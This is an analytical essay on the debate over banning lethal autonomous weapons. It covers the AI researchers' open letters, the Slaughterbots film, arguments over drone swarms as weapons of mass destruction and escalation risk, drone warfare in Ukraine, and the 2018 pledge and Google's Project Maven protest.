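When asked in 2019 for his argument against autonomous weapons, Walsh first said that machines have no compassion and should not decide who lives or dies. He then said the weapons could be weapons of mass destruction. He left the first argument out of the 2015 letter, which includes the second.

Supporters soon read their own reasons for a ban into the letter, though its text did not include them. The law and ethics scholar Ian Kerr thought the letter had quietly moved the debate from efficacy to morality, and took it to support the view that delegating life-and-death decisions to machines crosses a moral line. The journalist George Dvorsky, who had signed the letter, wrote in Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* that the signatories wanted to avoid a contest between greater-than-human intelligences, with people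 watching from the sidelines. Both men seem to have based their readings on the phrase "beyond meaningful human control", which can mean that no person made the moral decision or that no person could stop the machine.

### The signatures

More than 1,000 researchers had signed the letter on the day of release. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) circulated a copy with signatures from 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 others. By 2022 Russell put the figures at 4,667 and nearly 27,000.

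The signatories came from groups that otherwise had little in common. They included Noam Chomsky, Musk, Stephen Hawking, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn had also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) listed people from the centre among the signatories. Lucy Suchman of Lancaster University, who studies technology as a social scientist, also signed. So did Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the deep-learning methods behind modern AI, although they had earlier told Popular Science that apocalyptic talk about AI, of the kind heard from Hawking and Musk, was largely irrelevant and bad for the field.

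The letter showed governments that people who knew the technology took the weapons seriously, and it made the subject harder to dismiss as science fiction. Walsh recalls a senior United Nations official saying that scientists rarely speak with one voice, and that officials listen when they do. The signatures are weaker evidence of how widely researchers agreed, because nobody counted those who read the letter and declined to sign. The signatories were experts on whether such weapons could work, but most were not experts on whether governments would keep a treaty. Signing did not commit anyone to act, and a personal undertaking came only with the 2018 pledge.

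Some signatories later had second thoughts, including Mary-Anne Williams, a roboticist in Sydney. She signed in 2015 because she found state-sponsored killer robots terrifying, but two years later she told IEEE Spectrum that enforcing a ban would be "highly problematic" and might stop countries like Australia from building defensive robots while others ignored the rules.

### The campaign's welcome and Asaro's essay

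The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was delighted by the letter. Its *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) described the signatories as swelling the ranks of a growing movement. It italicized "years, not decades", understandably, since campaigners had been using a longer timescale. After remarking that the press had concentrated on Musk, Hawking and other famous men, it named ten women who had signed. It did not object to the letter's use of the word "offensive" or its lack of a moral argument.

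Peter Asaro, the philosopher who had co-founded ICRAC, went further and took up the researchers' argument. The week after the letter's release, which was also the week of the 70th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, he published an essay for the campaign in Scientific American titled *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*. He starts with the campaign's established points about distinction, proportionality and accountability, then credits the letter with pointing out threats to "regional and global stability as well as humanity". Only then does he ask what human life is worth if machines decide who dies.

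Asaro compared the letter with the manifesto against nuclear weapons that Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell issued in 1955. That manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, one of the seven organisations that had started the campaign, so the campaign's fear of mass destruction did not come entirely from AI safety.

Asaro and Stuart Russell had somewhat different catastrophes in mind, however. Asaro was most concerned about loss of control: hackers might turn the weapons on their owners, the machines might start or escalate a war without any human decision, and two autonomous forces might interact unpredictably. Russell's main scenario, in which one person gives an order and a million small weapons carry it out, requires no malfunction. Keeping a human in charge of every attack would guard against both dangers, but a reliable off switch would help only with loss of control.

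### Would a ban work, and would it cost lives?

Two days after the release, Evan Ackerman (2015), an editor at IEEE Spectrum, argued in *We should not ban 'Killer Robots,' and here's why* that no letter or treaty would stop people from building armed robots, so researchers should make the robots ethical. He compared them to self-driving cars, arguing that a car that drives 5 per cent more safely than its owner is worth having even if it sometimes crashes. A robot could use its sensors to check whether somebody has a weapon, is pointing it or has fired it, and might come to do this better than a soldier. If so, he suggested, there might be an obligation to develop it.

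Ackerman thought the letter's most significant assumption was that armed robots are more likely than armed humans to cause *unintended* deaths. That fairly describes much of what Human Rights Watch had written, but the researchers were worried about intended deaths. Making the robots more accurate would not address that worry, because a warlord could still use them to kill people deliberately.

On civilian casualties, Russell replies that the argument from accuracy rests on the assumption that armies will use autonomous weapons about as often, and in the same sort of places, as they now use remotely piloted drones. If the new weapon killed half as many bystanders per strike, but its owners and their imitators carried out ten times as many strikes because it was cheap and put no pilot at risk, five times as many bystanders would die. These numbers are only an illustration, and nobody in 2015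 could say what the real ones would be, but they show why better targeting does not guarantee fewer deaths. Arkin, who had argued for ethical robots for years, agreed that the present number of civilian deaths was unacceptable but called a ban premature. In *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, part of a debate with Steve Goose that Communications of the ACM arranged in response to the letter, he protested that he was not in favour of the weapons as such.

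The roboticist Jai Galliott, an early supporter of the campaign who had changed his mind, raised different objections in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (Galliott, 2015). He argued that no robot really kills without human intervention, because programmers and commanders are always involved, and that navies already have such weapons and nobody objects. He also argued that the signatories were really afraid of sentient robots, which he said will never exist, and that United Nations bans are "virtually useless", citing people maimed by recently laid mines.

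Walsh replied to Galliott in The Conversation within days. He cited the Korean sentry gun against the point about human involvement, but this doesn't quite answer Galliott, who was talking about the people who build and deploy the gun. Walsh's other replies were stronger. The naval guns are defensive, so the proposed ban wouldn't cover them, and the letter has nothing to do with sentience. In defense of bans, he pointed out that countries had destroyed 46 million landmines since the treaty against them, and that stigma had limited the use of mines and chemical weapons even where governments violated the treaties or never signed them. His main complaint was that Galliott never said where an arms race would end if nobody tried to stop it.

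Kerr gave a different answer to the claim that a ban would not stop people from building the weapons, saying "that is not the point". If it is wrong to let machines decide to kill, a treaty can rightly prohibit it even if some people break the treaty, much as laws prohibit murder. This defense does not work for the letter's own argument, which supports a ban in order to prevent an arms race. If the race continued despite a treaty, people who supported the treaty for that reason would have gained little, while those who supported it on moral grounds would still have their principle in law.

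The researchers therefore needed a ban to work at least partly, and the Kalashnikov comparison suggests how it might. No treaty can stop a hobbyist from arming a few drones, but it might keep arms manufacturers from making millions of them. The obvious difficulty is that the major powers would have to give up the weapons first. The Cipher Brief added that the ban on chemical weapons had not restrained Saddam Hussein or Bashar al-Assad, and that a successful ban needs a clear line between permitted and forbidden weapons. The British minister Michael Fallon used the lack of such a line as an objection in 2016, when AI researchers asked his government to consider a ban. He answered that it was "too soon to ban something we simply cannot define", a reply Russell later quoted to a committee of the UK Parliament.

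### The company founders' letter of 2017

Walsh helped to organise a second letter, for the same conference's meeting in Melbourne in August 2017. Its signatories were 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries, including Musk, Bengio, Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. Before that, only one company, the Canadian robot maker Clearpath Robotics, had formally called for a ban. Walsh told IEEE Spectrum that he wanted to show that industry shared the researchers' concerns, and to get the United Nations to move faster. The CCW's new Group of Governmental Experts was due to hold its first meeting on 21 August, but had cancelled it because a few governments had not paid their dues. Walsh complained that the talks had stalled for lack of a few hundred thousand dollars.

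The press release said the founders wanted the United Nations to ban the weapons, but the letter itself does not contain the word "ban". As published by the Future of Life Institute, *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) warns of a third revolution in warfare and of a Pandora's box that will be hard to close. It asks governments to work to prevent an arms race, protect civilians, and "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". Fortune (2017) noted that the letter was more cautious than its publicity. The legal scholar Crootof thought the vagueness was clearly intentional, and The Cipher Brief inferred that the founders agreed about the danger but not about the remedy.

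That inference is plausible, though several founders separately said they wanted a ban. Bengio said in the press release that he supported one because the weapons offended his sense of ethics, would probably lead to dangerous escalation, and would hurt the development of AI's good applications. Russell, who signed as the founder of a software company, warned again of swarms as weapons of mass destruction. Ryan Gariepy of Clearpath, the first to sign, also favoured a ban but told IEEE Spectrum that he had found no technical feature that makes a semi-autonomous weapon fully autonomous and that an outsider could easily check. He thought fail-safes that record who authorised an attack might be more practical.

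## Slaughterbots and the argument that cheap drones are weapons of mass destruction

In November 2017, three months after the company founders' letter, Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a film of about eight minutes. Russell had come to think that officials misunderstood his warnings. He told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that a very senior US defence official had assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the software that attacks humanity in the Terminator films. Russell wrote a one-page outline, the production company Space Digital turned it into a rather different script, and the institute paid for the film.

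*Slaughterbots* opens with a product launch, where the head of an arms company shows an audience a drone that fits in his palm, recognises faces and carries a small explosive charge. The drone blows open a dummy's skull. He says a $25 million order would buy enough drones to kill half a city. The film then shows news reports of massacres in which unknown attackers kill members of the US Congress and students at universities in several countries. Russell says at the end that the drones only combine and miniaturise technologies that already exist.

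The film premiered at the CCW's meeting in Geneva. Russell recalls in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, his essay for Issues in Science and Technology, that the Russian ambassador angrily asked why delegates were discussing science fiction, since such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. But many of Russell's AI colleagues thought the product launch was real, although every drone in it was computer-generated. Russell told Crowder that a crash programme could mass-produce the weapon in less than two years. A weapon that works half the time is good enough, whereas a self-driving car has to be almost perfectly reliable. The explosive was plausible too. In 2018 a Swiss government drone centre tested a three-gram charge on a model of a head and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive.

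The idea behind the film goes back at least to the World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016), which argued that autonomous weapons matter strategically mainly because of their "scalability", meaning that the owner can do more damage just by using more of them. Russell compared this to Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because software repeats the work. A thousand simultaneous drone attacks take roughly a thousand pilots if a person has to fly each drone, but only one person and a bigger budget if software picks the targets. Russell conceded that anyone who wanted only a few dozen drones might as well use pilots, so his argument is about attacks with tens of thousands.

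### Scharre's four assumptions

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon working group behind the 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), written at the Center for a New American Security, he called the film great propaganda but a miserable argument for a ban. He agreed that somebody could build the drones, but disputed the film's other assumptions: that governments will mass-produce them as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence works, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can organise huge coordinated attacks. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes him as saying these range from questionable to "completely fanciful". He wrote that the US government was already working on ways to jam, net and shoot down small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in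 the film.

Russell did not defend everything the fictional salesman claimed, but he knew of no effective defence against a large swarm. The US Navy had a laser that could bring down one fairly large drone at a time. Chicken wire might protect a parliament if it was put up beforehand, but it would do little for people at a bus stop. The computer-security researcher Nicholas Weaver also expected slaughterbots to arrive, and concluded that governments should fund research on defences cheap and open enough to deploy across cities and in police cars.

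In January 2018 Russell, Anthony Aguirre and two colleagues from the Future of Life Institute answered Scharre point by point. They argued that autonomous weapons could plausibly become weapons of mass destruction and that history did not support his claim that a ban would fail. Scharre ended the exchange by pointing out how much they agreed on. In an extract published by CNAS (2018), he wrote that both sides thought the same technology was feasible but disagreed about how politics and institutions would respond to it.

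They were also closer on terrorism than their articles suggest. Scharre thought nothing could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. Russell wanted a treaty only to keep large quantities of such weapons off the market, as the chemical weapons treaty does by making companies check their customers and report large orders. They still disagreed about whether governments would make such drones by the million and then lose some of them. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre noted that rebels had just attacked a Russian air base in Syria with 13 homemade drones. He expected bigger attacks with more autonomy, but not on a scale that amounted to mass destruction.

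### The sceptics among effective altruists

The film had millions of viewers, but it did not convince some people the institute might have expected to be allies. Effective altruists try to work out, often by explicit calculation, how to do the most good, and many prioritize preventing human extinction. Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, had the strong impression that many effective altruists thought autonomous weapons were unimportant. In November 2020 he published an essay on their online forum, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. He gave three reasons: small anti-personnel drones are potential weapons of mass destruction, autonomous weapons of all kinds make a great-power war more likely, and governing them would be practice for governing much more capable AI.

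Kyle Bogosian had posted a sceptic's case on the same forum in 2017, in response to the founders' letter. Aguirre, who wrote that he had never seen the sceptics' case in writing, found the post only after finishing his essay. Bogosian had served in a field artillery unit, and disclosed that he was starting work on a research proposal for the US Army. He thought that people who object to killing by machine have an unrealistic picture of killing by soldiers. When an officer calls for artillery fire, an observer passes on the coordinates, a fire direction centre checks them for friendly troops and civilians, and a gun crew fires. Nobody in the chain weighs the morality of the killing. If the strike goes wrong, the blame often falls on a commander whose procedures were bad, and Bogosian saw no reason why an engineer could not be blamed in the same way.

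This is a good reply to the claim that autonomous weapons would create an entirely new accountability gap, but a weaker one to the campaigners' demand for human control, because any of the people in that chain can notice something wrong and stop the attack. Aguirre did not pursue the matter. He called delegating the decision to kill a "deep moral error", but added that such concerns did not matter most in terms of expected utility. He and Bogosian therefore argued almost entirely about how many people would die, and left out the dignity argument, which many human-rights campaigners consider the most important.

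### Four hundred dollars a death

Aguirre defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person kill many others with very little support. Rifles and tanks do not qualify, since killing more people with them takes more soldiers. Bogosian argued in 2017 that insect-sized drones would be an expensive way to murder people, because a bullet costs 25 cents. A reader replied that the main cost of killing someone with a bullet is the labour, which autonomous weapons reduce.

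Aguirre estimated that a small drone with a bullet and smartphone parts might cost $100 in mass production. If half of the drones failed, each death would take two of them, or $200, which he doubled to cover delivery. At $400 a death, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million and take 200,000 drones, which he thought might fit in one shipping container. He compared this with a 100-kiloton nuclear weapon, which might kill 200,000 people in San Francisco but costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, after billions for development. The drones would also leave buildings standing, and an attacker could programme them to kill only one ethnic group, so he thought people would be more likely to use them.

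Maas, Matteucci and Cooke (2022), researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, checked these figures in *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*. Estimates for a North Korean nuclear warhead run from $18 million to $53 million, and an American B61 bomb costs about $4.9 million, so drones would not save money for a country that already had nuclear weapons. They might still appeal to a country that could not obtain uranium or plutonium. The researchers counted an event as a global catastrophe if it killed at least a million people across several regions. A swarm could kill as many people as the Hiroshima bomb and still fall well short of that threshold, and they doubted that anyone could soon buy enough drones to reach it.

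Bogosian replied in the comments on the essay. He estimated that drones costing $100 can fly about 100 metres, and that ones that can fly several kilometres cost several hundred or even several thousand dollars. At 20 kilometres an hour, he argued, a swarm released from a container would need half an hour to reach people ten kilometres away. The explosions would raise the alarm within minutes, and most people are inside a building or vehicle at any given time, where they would only have to stay until the batteries ran out. Attackers could open several containers around the city, but would then have to coordinate them. Bogosian added that nobody seemed to have developed such drones in the three years since the film, which suggested that they were harder to make or less useful than the institute claimed.

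This was speculative, as Aguirre said, but so was his own scenario. He objected that Bogosian assumed defences would improve but drones would not, and that protecting every street and school would be very expensive. He also cited the Turkish Kargu drone as evidence that companies were already developing such weapons. But the Kargu is the size of a dinner plate and, according to Russell, carries a three-pound explosive charge, so it is much closer to a small guided missile than to the palm-sized drone in the calculation.

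Both men's conclusions depend on the price of a drone and the share of drones that kill someone. The cost per death is twice the price divided by that share. If the drones need a range of several kilometres and cost $500 each, and one in ten kills someone, each death costs $10,000 and 100,000 deaths cost $1 billion. That is 25 times Aguirre's figure, but well within the budget of a medium-sized country.

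### What drones have done in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine now allows a partial test of these assumptions, and the doubts about production have held up worst. Maas and colleagues relied on a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 military attack drones in a decade. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, and by 2025 were making 4.5 million a year of a single type, the small "first-person view" drone that a pilot steers using its camera. The forecasters presumably had larger aircraft in mind, but small drones turned out to matter more.

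Aguirre's success rate of one death for every two drones looks too high, at least against soldiers who expect the attack and have jammers and trenches. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, from the Ukrainian state outlet UNITED24 Media, reports an estimate that drones kill or severely wound 35,000 Russian troops each month. If Ukraine uses its small drones as fast as it made them in 2025, it uses about 375,000 a month, or eleven for each casualty. The comparison is very rough, because other kinds of drones cause some of the casualties and many of the small ones attack vehicles. Unprepared civilians would be easier to kill. Even at eleven drones per death, killing 100,000 people would take 1.1 million drones, about a quarter of Ukraine's output for 2025.

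Bogosian's point about range holds only for very small drones. In January 2026, Russian drones systematically attacked Ukrainian supply routes up to 100 kilometres behind the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. The Strategist describes Ukrainian drones that reach beyond 100 kilometres and lock on to the target by themselves at the end of the flight. But long-range drones are much bigger than the one in the film, so 200,000 of them would not fit into a container.

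People did find countermeasures to drones, as Scharre expected, but Russell was right not to rely on them. Jamming the radio link between a drone and its pilot was a serious obstacle until Ukraine and Russia both found ways around it. Some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable many kilometres long, which nobody can jam. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) puts the share of drones with these cables at 32% for Ukraine and 24% for Russia. Other drones carry software that steers them over the last stretch to the target after the link has failed. Ukraine began using this software on a large scale in 2025, according to Trench Art. One Ukrainian module that runs it costs about $50.

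A drone with such a module is usually not an autonomous weapon, because the pilot has already chosen the target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* concludes that the systems in use typically do not find, select and attack targets on their own. In October 2025 Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that most drones at the front were remotely controlled and did not cooperate with each other. Developers said much the same in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, though one who builds drones for Ukraine's National Guard said both sides already had the capability and would use it more within 18 months. Euromaidan Press also reports that Ukrainian units have flown over a hundred missions with software that lets a group of drones decide which one strikes first, but that real swarms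 have proved much harder to build than developers expected.

It is getting harder to tell which drones are autonomous weapons. Ukraine's defence ministry says that some long-range drones now navigate by comparing the ground below with satellite images, switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach, and use AI to identify military equipment in live video (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system*, 2026). A drone like this becomes an autonomous weapon once a person chooses only the area and the software picks the target.

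A country at war can make small lethal drones by the million, and they can kill and maim on an enormous scale. But Ukraine has done this with a large force of pilots, and Aguirre's argument is about what one person could do without an army. No battle has yet tested that. The deadliest use of small drones so far would mostly have been legal under the proposed treaty, which is a little uncomfortable for its advocates. Replacing the pilots is a matter of software, though, and jamming gives both armies a strong reason to do it.

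### The chance of a great-power war

Aguirre's argument about war applies to a much wider class of weapons. He expected autonomous weapons to make assassinations easier and harder to trace, to tempt governments into attacks that put none of their own people at risk, and to upset the military balance, because software changes faster than ships and tanks. He worried most about machines fighting other machines. Commanders want to know what a weapon will do, but an enemy who can also predict its behavior can exploit it. Designers will therefore make their weapons less predictable, and faster than a human can follow, so two automated forces might escalate a clash before anyone could intervene.

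One reader denied that this dilemma exists. In computer security, systems resist attack because their designers understand them thoroughly, and randomness is confined to a few places such as secret keys. The same approach may work for a drone's software, but tactics are different because an army can understand its own swarm perfectly and still not know how it will behave against a swarm that the enemy has kept secret.

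Scharre, who had ridiculed the film, takes this danger seriously. On the podcast he compared it to a "flash crash", in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse within moments. Stock exchanges can halt trading during a crash, but two armies have no outside authority to stop a "flash war".

The essay also calculates when replacing soldiers with machines would cause more deaths than it prevents. Suppose that *N* soldiers would die in a conventional war, that *M* people would die if it turned nuclear, and that using machines raises the chance of nuclear war by *p*. The machines would save *N* lives but cause *p* × *M* deaths on average, so more people would die on average if *p* is greater than *N* divided by *M*. With 50,000 soldiers and a billion deaths in the nuclear war, an increase of one in 20,000 would cancel the benefit.

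Aguirre cites estimates of 0.5% to 20% for the chance of a nuclear war between great powers over the next few decades, and thinks such a war would kill between one and seven billion people. He then supposes that autonomous weapons raise that chance by a tenth, for example from 20% to 22%. At the low end, this adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of a war that kills one billion people, or 500,000 expected deaths. At the high end, it adds two percentage points to the chance of a war that kills seven billion, or 140 million expected deaths.

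Bogosian compared this with the lives that automation might save. About 87,000 people a year were dying in wars that involved states. If automation cut that by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 lives in thirty years, slightly more than Aguirre's lowest figure. But Bogosian thought it more reasonable to use middle values of four billion deaths and a 10% chance of war. With those values, raising the chance of war by a tenth would add 40 million expected deaths, about 60 times the number of lives automation would save. He accepted that the risk of nuclear escalation mattered much more than the direct effects, and disputed only the size of the increase, which he thought would be less than a tenth.

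With Bogosian's middle values, automation does more harm than good if it raises the chance of nuclear war from 10% to more than about 10.02%. Nobody can forecast war that precisely, and neither Aguirre's tenth nor Bogosian's quarter was derived from evidence. If autonomous weapons made nuclear war a tenth *less* likely, the same arithmetic would be an overwhelming argument for building them. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether the weapons make nuclear war more likely or less likely.

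Bogosian gave reasons to expect less escalation. When a clash destroys only machines, there are no dead soldiers to avenge, and one government can pay the other for the damage. He also asked how the weapons could seem so safe to their owners that they start more wars, and yet be so likely to escalate. Both claims can be true, since a leader may notice that no pilots are at risk and overlook how the other side's machines will react. As a student, he had worked out a model of whether governments would fight more often. It assumed that half of those killed in war are civilians. Under that assumption, robots would increase total deaths only if governments counted the difference between losing soldiers and losing machines as more than a third of the whole cost of a war. He thought total deaths could rise or fall, and noted that remotely piloted weapons would have the same effect as autonomous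 ones.

Experience since then has not settled the question. Scharre told Rodriguez, the podcast's host, that he could see arguments on both sides. Countries cannot compare their algorithms the way they can count each other's tanks, so they may overestimate their chances and attack. Yet better surveillance makes surprise attacks harder, and drones seem to have made the front in Ukraine more static because neither side can gather troops without being seen. But people fly most of those drones, so the war provides hardly any evidence about how two automated forces would behave.

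Two studies of catastrophic risk agree with Aguirre that escalation is a serious danger, but neither proposes a ban as the remedy. Maas and colleagues think AI in and around nuclear weapons is much more likely to cause a global catastrophe than swarms are. *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, a Founders Pledge report that advises philanthropists, calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier" for great-power war. It recommends that donors support research and confidence-building measures among the few countries most likely to use the weapons, rather than a legally binding ban. Such measures can be as simple as telling a rival about a new weapon before deploying it.

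This disagreement follows from the argument. A ban on drones that hunt people would not affect two countries' automated air defences or software that warns of a missile attack. Aguirre did not want to prohibit missile defences, and instead proposed governing them through agreements on things like human control and tracking.

### Practice for governing general AI

Aguirre's argument from precedent would hold even if the weapons never killed large numbers of people. The Future of Life Institute had already suggested in March 2020, in the notes to *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre*, that rules for these weapons would set precedents for international agreements on AI. Aguirre developed the idea with artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Both technologies would be dangerous at first because they work badly, and later because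 they work well. Countries might neglect safety in a race to build either one, for fear of coming second, and governments would want to keep their work on both secret.

An agreement on AGI would need the cooperation of armed forces, but bodies working on AI rules, such as the OECD, mostly leave out military matters. Aguirre considered autonomous weapons the easiest place to start. Most AI researchers opposed an arms race in them, 61% of people in one international survey opposed their use, and few companies made money from the kinds a treaty might ban.

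Bogosian drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same comparison. He thought that armed forces would test lethal machines more strictly than anyone tests civilian AI, and that safety researchers should help them and learn from the work. He argued that people would not want to ban AGI, so they should practise building AI safely, and a ban on autonomous weapons would give up that practice. Aguirre answered that hardly anyone proposed to ban every autonomous weapon, and that engineers could still practise on missile defences and non-lethal systems. This seems to answer Bogosian's objection to a ban on anti-personnel weapons, but not to the comprehensive ban that campaigners used to demand. Bogosian's expectation of strict testing also fits peacetime better than a war in which engineers rush to get around the latest jamming.

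Later events have supported his other objection. He warned that a treaty on AI weapons looked easy only because the weapons were not yet very useful, and that it would become harder as they proved effective in battle. Ukraine now has about 500 drone manufacturers, and many of their customers owe their lives to the drones. Palm-sized drones built for assassination still have few defenders, but governments will be more wary of any rule that might also cover the drones they rely on.

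Aguirre also posted the essay on the forum LessWrong, where several readers doubted that regulation would help. One thought there was at least a 30% chance that a company would develop AGI for science or profit, in which case a treaty about warfare would matter little. Aguirre agreed that this might happen and said it made sense to prepare for more than one future. The same reader feared that a useless treaty would use up goodwill needed later for a treaty on AGI. Aguirre saw no reason to believe that goodwill was in fixed supply and expected one agreement to make the next easier, though he admitted that political capital might sometimes get used up in this way. Neither had much evidence, and the United Nations talks have not yet produced a treaty that could provide it.

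The readers also wanted to see a workable rule before any campaign. One pointed out that requiring a "human in the loop" would change little if the human pressed "confirm" every time, which is also why campaigners insist on *meaningful* control. Another argued that most regulation does more harm than good and that nobody corrects it once it is in force, so the institute needed to show that its proposal would be an exception. Aguirre replied that armed forces will have some policy on these weapons regardless, and that the right comparison was with arms-control agreements such as the ban on biological weapons, not with rules for industry. He thought a well-designed agreement could do only mild harm at worst, whereas an arms race might end in catastrophe. That is a reason to accept some risk of a poor treaty, but it does not answer the request for a rule that inspectors could apply.

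Russell describes a possible compromise that supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons discussed in late 2019 at Max Tegmark's house in Boston. After much fruitless debate, they considered a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons below a certain weight and explosive charge. The model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Such a rule would prohibit the swarm in *Slaughterbots* but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft. Russell thought it would be better than nothing but far from ideal, because governments would in effect accept that machines may decide whom to kill, and manufacturers would keep pushing against the limit. Choosing the limit has also become harder since 2019, because one high enough to cover the small drones used in Ukraine would require armies to give up the autonomous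 version of one of their most effective weapons.

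## The 2018 pledge and what its signatories did next

In July 2018, eight months after releasing *Slaughterbots*, the Future of Life Institute asked AI researchers and companies to renounce autonomous weapons themselves instead of waiting for governments. Signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support" any work to develop, make, sell or use such weapons. DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018) notes that some of them had signed the earlier letters but had never made such a promise individually.

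Max Tegmark announced the pledge in Stockholm on 18 July, at the annual AI conference where Walsh and his colleagues had released the two earlier letters. By then more than 160 organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries had signed, according to *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018). By August 2026 the pledge had 5,218 signatures.

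### Both cases in one text

The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) begins with the principle that "the decision to take a human life should never be delegated to a machine". This is close to the human-rights campaign's dignity argument, which the 2015 letter had left out. The pledge then gives a "moral component", that machines should not make life-taking decisions for which other people, or nobody, will be culpable. This argument about the accountability gap was also missing from the 2015 letter.

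The pledge then makes what it calls a "powerful pragmatic argument" that the weapons would destabilise every country. They would make killing less risky, less difficult and harder to trace, and a single group could start an arms race that governments have no means of managing. The pledge adds that the weapons could become instruments of violence and oppression, "especially when linked to surveillance and data systems". A government that already keeps a database of faces and knows where everyone's phone is would have most of what it needs to send drones after its critics. The 2015 letter had mentioned dictators but not surveillance databases, which AI ethics advocates had been worrying about for other reasons.

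Anyone who signed the pledge therefore accepted both cases, which does not seem to have deterred either group. The Future of Life Institute's list of signatories includes Stuart Russell, Jaan Tallinn and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research group at Berkeley, all of whom worry about catastrophic risk. It also includes Lucy Suchman, the weapons-policy group Article 36, Colombia's campaign to ban landmines, and Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Mary-Anne Williams, the roboticist who had come to doubt that anyone could enforce a ban, signed as well. Her signature may be consistent with that doubt, since a personal promise does not depend on what other countries do.

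In the press release, Conn also explains that the organisers meant weapons that can identify, target and kill a person with no human making the final decision. They excluded the drones of the time, which people controlled. They also excluded systems that only defend against other weapons, because "lethal" implies killing a human. This definition works better than the word "offensive" in the 2015 letter because it covers the South Korean sentry gun in its automatic mode. But the text that people signed does not include this explanation.

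### The Google employees and Project Maven

Google's employees were meanwhile protesting against military work that the pledge would not have covered. The company was supplying AI to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. In April 2018 more than 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war", and asked it to cancel the project and to publish and enforce a policy against ever building warfare technology.

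The employees objected to how their own work would be used. In the passages that Common Dreams (2018) quotes, they refused to assist "military surveillance" with "potentially lethal outcomes", and argued that Google differed from other contractors because it reached into the lives of billions of users. Peter Asaro of ICRAC publicly supported them, and more than a dozen had resigned by the time he wrote. He linked Maven to autonomous weapons because it aimed to make drones better at identifying humans. A Maven drone was not an autonomous weapon, since a person still had to decide on a strike, but software that can find people in video is much of what a drone would need to hunt them on its own.

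The protest won two concessions within about two months. Google told its staff that it would not renew the Maven contract, and on 7 June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. According to Data Center Dynamics, they ruled out weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violates international norms. This was less than the employees had asked for. Pichai said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to SpaceWar's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reported that he did not specify how anyone would hold the company to the principles.

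Palantir took over Google's work on Maven, and a contract once worth a few million dollars has since grown into a $13 billion business, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. The protest therefore led Google to leave the project but didn't stop it. In March 2026, some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had walked away in 2018.

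The employees had leverage that the pledge lacks, because Google needed them to come to work. A boycott earlier that year had worked similarly. Dozens of AI and robotics experts refused to deal with KAIST, a South Korean university, over its reported work with a defence firm. The university responded by promising not to research autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control" (Meyer, 2018, *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone*).

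Google DeepMind, a London-based AI laboratory, gave up very little by signing the pledge in July 2018, because its parent company had promised six weeks earlier not to work on weapons at all.

### What counts as support

The pledge does not define "support", and it includes no way to check what signatories do or penalise those who break it. An engineer who writes the targeting software for a drone that hunts people has clearly broken it. It is less clear whether a company breaks the pledge by selling a general-purpose chatbot to an army, which might use the chatbot to write memos or to choose targets. The same question applies to Google's release of its Gemma 4 model under an open licence, which lets a weapons manufacturer use the model without asking. If such a release counts as support, hardly anyone who publishes useful AI research can keep the pledge. But if only custom-built weapons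 software counts, a company could supply nearly everything else an autonomous weapon needs and still claim to have kept its word.

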